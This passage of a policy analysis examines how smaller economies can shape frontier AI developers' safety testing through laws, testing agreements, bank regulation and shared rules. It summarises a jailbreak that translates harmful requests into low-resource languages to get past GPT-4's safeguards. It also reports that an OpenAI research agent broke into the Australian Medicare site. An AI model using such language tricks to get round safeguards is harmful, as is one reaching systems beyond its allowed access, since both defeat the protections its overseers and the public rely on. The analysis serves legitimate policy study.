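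Data centers are a more practical place to start, because a government can attach conditions to their permits and power connections. But if Malaysia asks for model testing and Indonesia offers the same land and power without it, the developer can build on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Johor. The ministries that attract investment usually want jobs and tax revenue, and may know little about model testing.

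There is no clear public case of a smaller economy exchanging data center sites, chips, minerals or workers for a binding commitment on how a developer tests its models. Australia has come closest, since its planned conditions for AI investment now include frontier safety, but these are still proposals.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's make smaller economies less dependent on American developers. The best ones are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months, but that gap doesn't matter for many uses. A government that can move its schools and offices to a downloaded model can therefore threaten more credibly to block ChatGPT. It would still need chips to run the model, and would depend on American export policy for advanced chips.

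Switching to an open-weight model also creates a safety problem. A developer can add a safeguard to a hosted model for all its users in a day, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can remove many of the safeguards from their own copies. A ministry that switches therefore has to test the model, monitor its use and fix any problems itself, or pay someone else to do so.

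## What does reach safety testing: larger markets' laws, testing agreements and buyers

Developers subject to a safety law often mention it in the documents that explain how they test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all published or updated such documents between April and July 2026, after the South Korean and Vietnamese laws took effect. The documents are therefore a direct way to check which governments' laws the companies had in mind.

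### The laws that developers mention

OpenAI ties its framework to law most explicitly. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, and it cites those of California and the EU. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law, SB 53, and for "other regulatory requirements" that it doesn't name. xAI (2026) credits the EU's code of practice for its list of main risks. Meta presents its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and Google its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), as company policy.

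| Developer | Text | Laws mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| Anthropic | Description of its compliance framework, July 2026 | SB 53 |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | The EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | None |
| Google | Overview, risk process and disclosure rules of its Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | None directly; a footnote links to Anthropic's post on SB 53 |

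No law of South Korea, Vietnam or any other smaller economy appears in these texts. The closest is OpenAI's general reference to "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions". OpenAI makes one subsidiary responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible for the EU, but assigns nobody to the rest of the world.

But a law can influence a company that doesn't mention it. In December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that its framework complied with California's law. The June 2026 version leaves out that statement, although the law still applied.

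Meta's framework mentions no law, but parts of it closely match California's SB 53. Meta counts a model as frontier AI if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. It also promises to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and to protect employees who report dangers. South Korea uses the same compute threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't show which law Meta had in mind. The internal-use summaries suggest it was SB 53, which specifically requires them.

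*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, cites a survey of almost 3,000 companies in which nearly half of those mentioning the EU's AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. This doesn't prove that the Act changed anything, because a company can mention a law in its annual report without running any new tests.

### What California, New York and the EU require

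California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping the developer's control. Developers must also send the results of their risk assessments to California's emergency services office, normally every three months, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

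The law also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Davis Polk, another law firm, points out that this makes it more than a disclosure law. If a company promises a test and skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and the state has already begun registering the companies the act covers. According to 김, these companies will have to publish their safety policies and a transparency report on their models, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

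The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties, which apply even to companies that don't sign it. Companies that sign agree to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the extracts in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They must also keep safeguards and cybersecurity in place throughout the model's life, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) shows. The code normally calls for outside evaluators too, though the developer chooses them.

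These laws let companies set the most important numbers. For example, Meta wants a model to refuse or respond safely to at least 80 percent of the prompts in a test on biological weapons, and to at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier models. A smaller economy could require a higher pass rate, but its officials would first need to know which tests are any good.

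### Did the larger markets change the testing?

Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the policies against 65 criteria, notes that legislation uses them as a source and point of reference. Even California and the EU have therefore partly required what the leading companies were already doing.

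European influence shows most clearly in how developers treat harmful manipulation, which includes using AI to run large campaigns to distort public opinion. The EU code lists it among the four risks that every signatory must consider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed at least the code's safety chapter, and all four include harmful manipulation in their current frameworks. Anthropic covers it in its compliance framework but sets no threshold for it in its voluntary policy. Meta refused to sign the code, and its framework covers only cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

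This pattern is hard to explain without the code, but adding a risk to the list doesn't necessarily lead to much testing. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Europe has probably had more effect on which risks the companies consider than on what they measure.

South Korea's Article 32 doesn't specify an unusual risk or test, so any effect on companies' frameworks would be harder to identify. If Australia requires reports of misaligned behavior, as officials are considering, researchers will be able to check whether the companies' next frameworks include that duty.

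The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that all five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

Meta's framework became longer and in some ways more permissive. The 2025 version required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level and not to release one at the "high" level. The April 2026 version allows Meta to continue development or release the model in these cases if safeguards reduce the risk enough. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 under these rules. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says its testers rated the model "high" before safeguards were added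 and "moderate or lower" afterward.

SB 53 may have contributed to the change, since a company that is legally required to keep its promises has a reason to make them more flexible. Meta could also have decided that its old rule was impractical. The law didn't prevent Meta from relaxing the rule.

There was also a gap between OpenAI's documents and its practice. In May 2026 the company wrote that it runs models in isolated environments with "restricted egress by default", so they normally can't connect freely to outside systems. The next month, one of its internal agents broke into the Australian Medicare site. The agent was doing internet research, so it presumably had an exception to the default. The incident was far too small to count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

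### Why a small fine works in California

A $1 million penalty is 50 times South Korea's maximum fine, but it equals about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. That is far too small to explain why the companies comply.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California too, so its officials can question executives, obtain documents and take a company to court without asking a foreign government for help. People suing a company could also use a finding that it broke its own safety promises. And the developers can't credibly threaten to leave, because their staff, investors and many of their customers are there.

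Europe relies more on its market and on larger fines. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum would have been about $138 million in 2025.

Anthropic also wanted some of this regulation. It has argued that lying about compliance with a safety framework should be explicitly illegal, and that the rules should apply only to the largest developers. A company that already spends money on testing benefits if the law makes its competitors do the same.

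People in smaller economies also benefit from larger markets' laws, because a developer that fixes a dangerous model for California normally fixes it for Malaysia too. But Malaysians have no say if California weakens its law.

### The promise companies made in Seoul

One smaller economy, South Korea, appears in Anthropic's documents, but not because of a law. Anthropic lists several of its safety practices under the commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR reports that 12 companies had published one by December 2025.

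The timing suggests that the summit influenced the companies. Google published its first framework on May 17, 2024, four days before it began. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Meta released its first on February 3, a week before that summit, and Google revised its own the next day.

Meta is the best example of a company that the Seoul commitments may have influenced, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies by then. Meta's first framework included rules on when to stop development, which are step 4 on the 0-to-4 scale if Meta was prepared to follow them. South Korea shares the credit with Britain, and the commitments carried no penalty. Still, hosting a meeting with a public deadline may have influenced Meta's safety rules more than Article 32 has so far.

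### What a testing agreement gives a government

South Korea's AI safety institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on June 17, 2026. The two will share testing methods, benchmarks and good practices for high-risk fields, and exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. 김 reported that they left specific projects and dates for later talks. It was OpenAI's fourth such agreement, after those with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*).

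Neither report mentions access to models before release. That matters because "cooperation on testing" can mean anything from exchanging papers to trying to break an unreleased product:

| What the developer provides | What the institute can do |
|---|---|
| Methods and benchmarks | Improve its own tests |
| Ordinary access to a released model | Find faults that any skilled customer could find |
| Access before release | Report faults while the developer can still delay or change the launch |
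| A version without safeguards, with details of how the safeguards work | Measure what the model can do and look for weaknesses in the protection |

The agreement may also help South Korea apply its AI law. In June the government still held that no model met the 10²⁶ test, and 박 expects that officials will need developers' help to check. But OpenAI has little reason to volunteer a number that would give it new legal duties.

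Anthropic signed a similar agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025 and one with the Australian government in spring 2026. Both cover cooperation on evaluating models. But when Anthropic gave examples in July 2026 of outside organizations that had tested its models, the only government bodies it named were the British and American institutes. Though the list wasn't meant to be complete, it suggests that Anthropic does its deeper work with those two institutes.

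Britain's institute has the best record of getting developers to change their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some of them by changing the systems. Anthropic said the British and American institutes had found ways around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of them as a result. These changes count as step 4 because they affected users everywhere and concerned severe risks.

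No British law forced the companies to cooperate. They did so mainly because the institute can do work they find useful, though Britain is also a larger market than South Korea or Australia. The institute employs many specialists, some of whom came from the developers. Accepting its help also carries little risk, because the developer still decides what to fix and when to release the model. That freedom is also the main weakness of these agreements. The testers can't make a company fix an expensive problem, and they may hesitate to publish what they found if they want access to the next model.

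There is no comparable public record for the institutes in Seoul, Tokyo, Singapore or Canberra. Singapore and Japan have taken part in joint tests by a network of government institutes, including a test of two models in ten languages. The testers found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. Both models had open weights, so the institutes could test them without special permission from the developers.

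Language is a good specialty for a small institute. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. They got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time when they could try each request in several of these languages. Anyone with a translation program can use such a weakness, so if Korean testers find that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean, the developer has a reason to fix the model worldwide.

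### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada got OpenAI to change a safety procedure without an AI law or a testing agreement. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the messages didn't show a credible and imminent plan.

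When the press reported this later in February, Canadian ministers called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa to explain why nobody had warned the police and what the company would do differently. After the meeting, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he was disappointed that OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety measures.

Two days later OpenAI sent the government a list of changes. It had made its rules for contacting the police more flexible, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a report. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better ways to catch banned users who return, as the attacker had done by opening a second account. OpenAI said it would have reported the first account under its new rules. Solomon then pressed the company to apply those rules to older cases and to involve Canadian experts in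 reviewing threats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April.

The police contact is step 2. The new reporting rules are at least step 3 if OpenAI applies them in every country, as its description suggests. They could also count as step 4, because reporting incidents is part of safety practice, but they don't affect how OpenAI tests a model or decides whether to release it.

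Canada deserves much of the credit. Its ministers made the demand, and OpenAI answered them within days. News coverage and the prospect of lawsuits also put pressure on the company, and both would have existed without the ministers. Canada's influence came from a terrible event that OpenAI could plausibly have helped prevent, so another government can't count on the same influence over a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

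More reporting is not always better. If one user in 10 million were planning an attack, and the company reported nearly all such users but also wrongly reported one in 100,000 of the others, the police would receive about 100 mistaken reports for every correct one. Each mistaken report could send officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel or was unwell. A law could have set limits on such reports after public debate, but here a company and a few ministers worked out the rules in about two weeks.

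### How a bank regulator reaches a developer

A financial regulator can't easily inspect a model in California, but it can inspect the bank that uses one. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses the country's banks, reviewed how some of them managed AI in 2024 and published a set of good practices. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, explains how these work:

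1. The bank finds out what its AI systems do and tests them before and after they go into service.
2. It asks its suppliers to tell it when they change a model.
3. It keeps records of all this for inspectors.
4. If the bank falls short, the regulator can take that into account when it assesses the bank's risks and may examine it more closely.

The practices aren't binding, and the regulator can't fine a bank just for departing from them. But a bank needs its license and deals with the same inspectors year after year, so it has good reasons to follow the advice. Indonesia's financial regulator, the OJK, has also issued guidance on how banks should govern AI. Both countries could issue this guidance without first passing a general AI law.

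Local tests can find problems that the developer missed. Suppose a model misreads 2 percent of English loan files but 6 percent of Indonesian ones. In a test with 500 Indonesian files, a bank would expect about 30 errors instead of the 10 implied by the English rate, a gap too large to be luck. The bank could then have staff check the files or choose another model.

The bank needs a contract that passes these demands on to the developer. Kashyap recommends that buyers ask for advance notice of updates, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections and the right to suspend use. They should also get the supplier's account of what the model is for, where it fails and how the supplier tested it. The EU code includes a form they can copy. If a supplier refuses, the bank has to do more tests itself, use the model for less or do without it.

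Some of these terms require almost no change from a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already let business customers keep using a fixed version of a model for some time and announce when they will retire it. Other terms are harder to get, because a developer with thousands of customers won't want a separate incident deadline for each. Many banks also buy models through a cloud company or a software firm, which adds another contract between them and the developer.

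Buyers can have more influence than a government. Anthropic's largest customer probably brings in several times as much revenue as all of South Korea. If that customer refused to use a model until an outside group had tested it, Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to agree to the test than if South Korea asked for it.

But banks mostly care whether a model makes mistakes with their customers' money or exposes their data. They have no particular reason to ask whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Most of their demands lead to better documents and more careful use, which are steps 1 and 2. Cybersecurity is the main exception, because a model could be used to break into their own systems.

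### Rules that several countries share

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and added one on generative AI in 2025. The guides recommend practices such as human oversight, testing and incident reporting. Both are voluntary, and nobody checks whether developers follow them. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up a network on AI safety, which could let officials share test results and expertise.

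ASEAN normally acts by consensus, so a binding rule would need the support of governments with very different interests. Singapore wants to host AI companies, Vietnam wants control over political content, and Indonesia and Malaysia are competing for data centers. A voluntary guide avoids these conflicts because it requires nothing. Officials in countries with few specialists can still use it when they write contracts or first drafts of laws.

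Other proposals would bring together middle-sized countries from several regions. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries to act together so that they wouldn't have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. On frontier AI, they could share a testing institute, set a common rule on market access or jointly develop a model. A joint model would be the most expensive option and would have the least effect on how existing developers test their own models.

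With a common rule, South Korea, Brazil, Japan and Australia could ask for changes that none of them could get alone. Together they accounted for 12.7 percent of Claude.ai use in 2025. By the same rough conversion as before, that is about 5.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or $2.5 billion a year at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. If a fifth of that were profit, Anthropic would earn about $500 million a year from the four countries, more than twice the roughly $210 million that one training run at South Korea's threshold would cost.

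There are serious objections. Negotiations could take years, while developers release new models every few months. Each member could still leave the testing to the others, and the United States could still threaten tariffs. If the group's evaluation took too long, a developer could withhold its newest model from every member, so a delay that once affected only Australia would also affect Brazil and Japan.

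A narrow agreement would avoid some of these problems. The countries could agree on one test that larger markets neglect, such as whether safeguards work in the countries' own languages, and publish the results for every major model. Each government would still decide what to do about a model that failed. The institutes could begin with models already on sale, so they wouldn't need a developer's permission or a treaty.

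Smaller economies could also influence safety testing through international standards. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires each developer to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry practice into its framework. OpenAI and xAI both refer to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and Anthropic is certified to it. National standards bodies write ISO standards together, and each has one vote on the final text, so South Korea's vote counts as much as the United States'. If smaller economies got a good test into such a standard, SB 53 would require developers to explain how they use the standard. But writing standards is slow, companies send many of the experts, and a developer could satisfy the law by explaining its approach without adopting the test.
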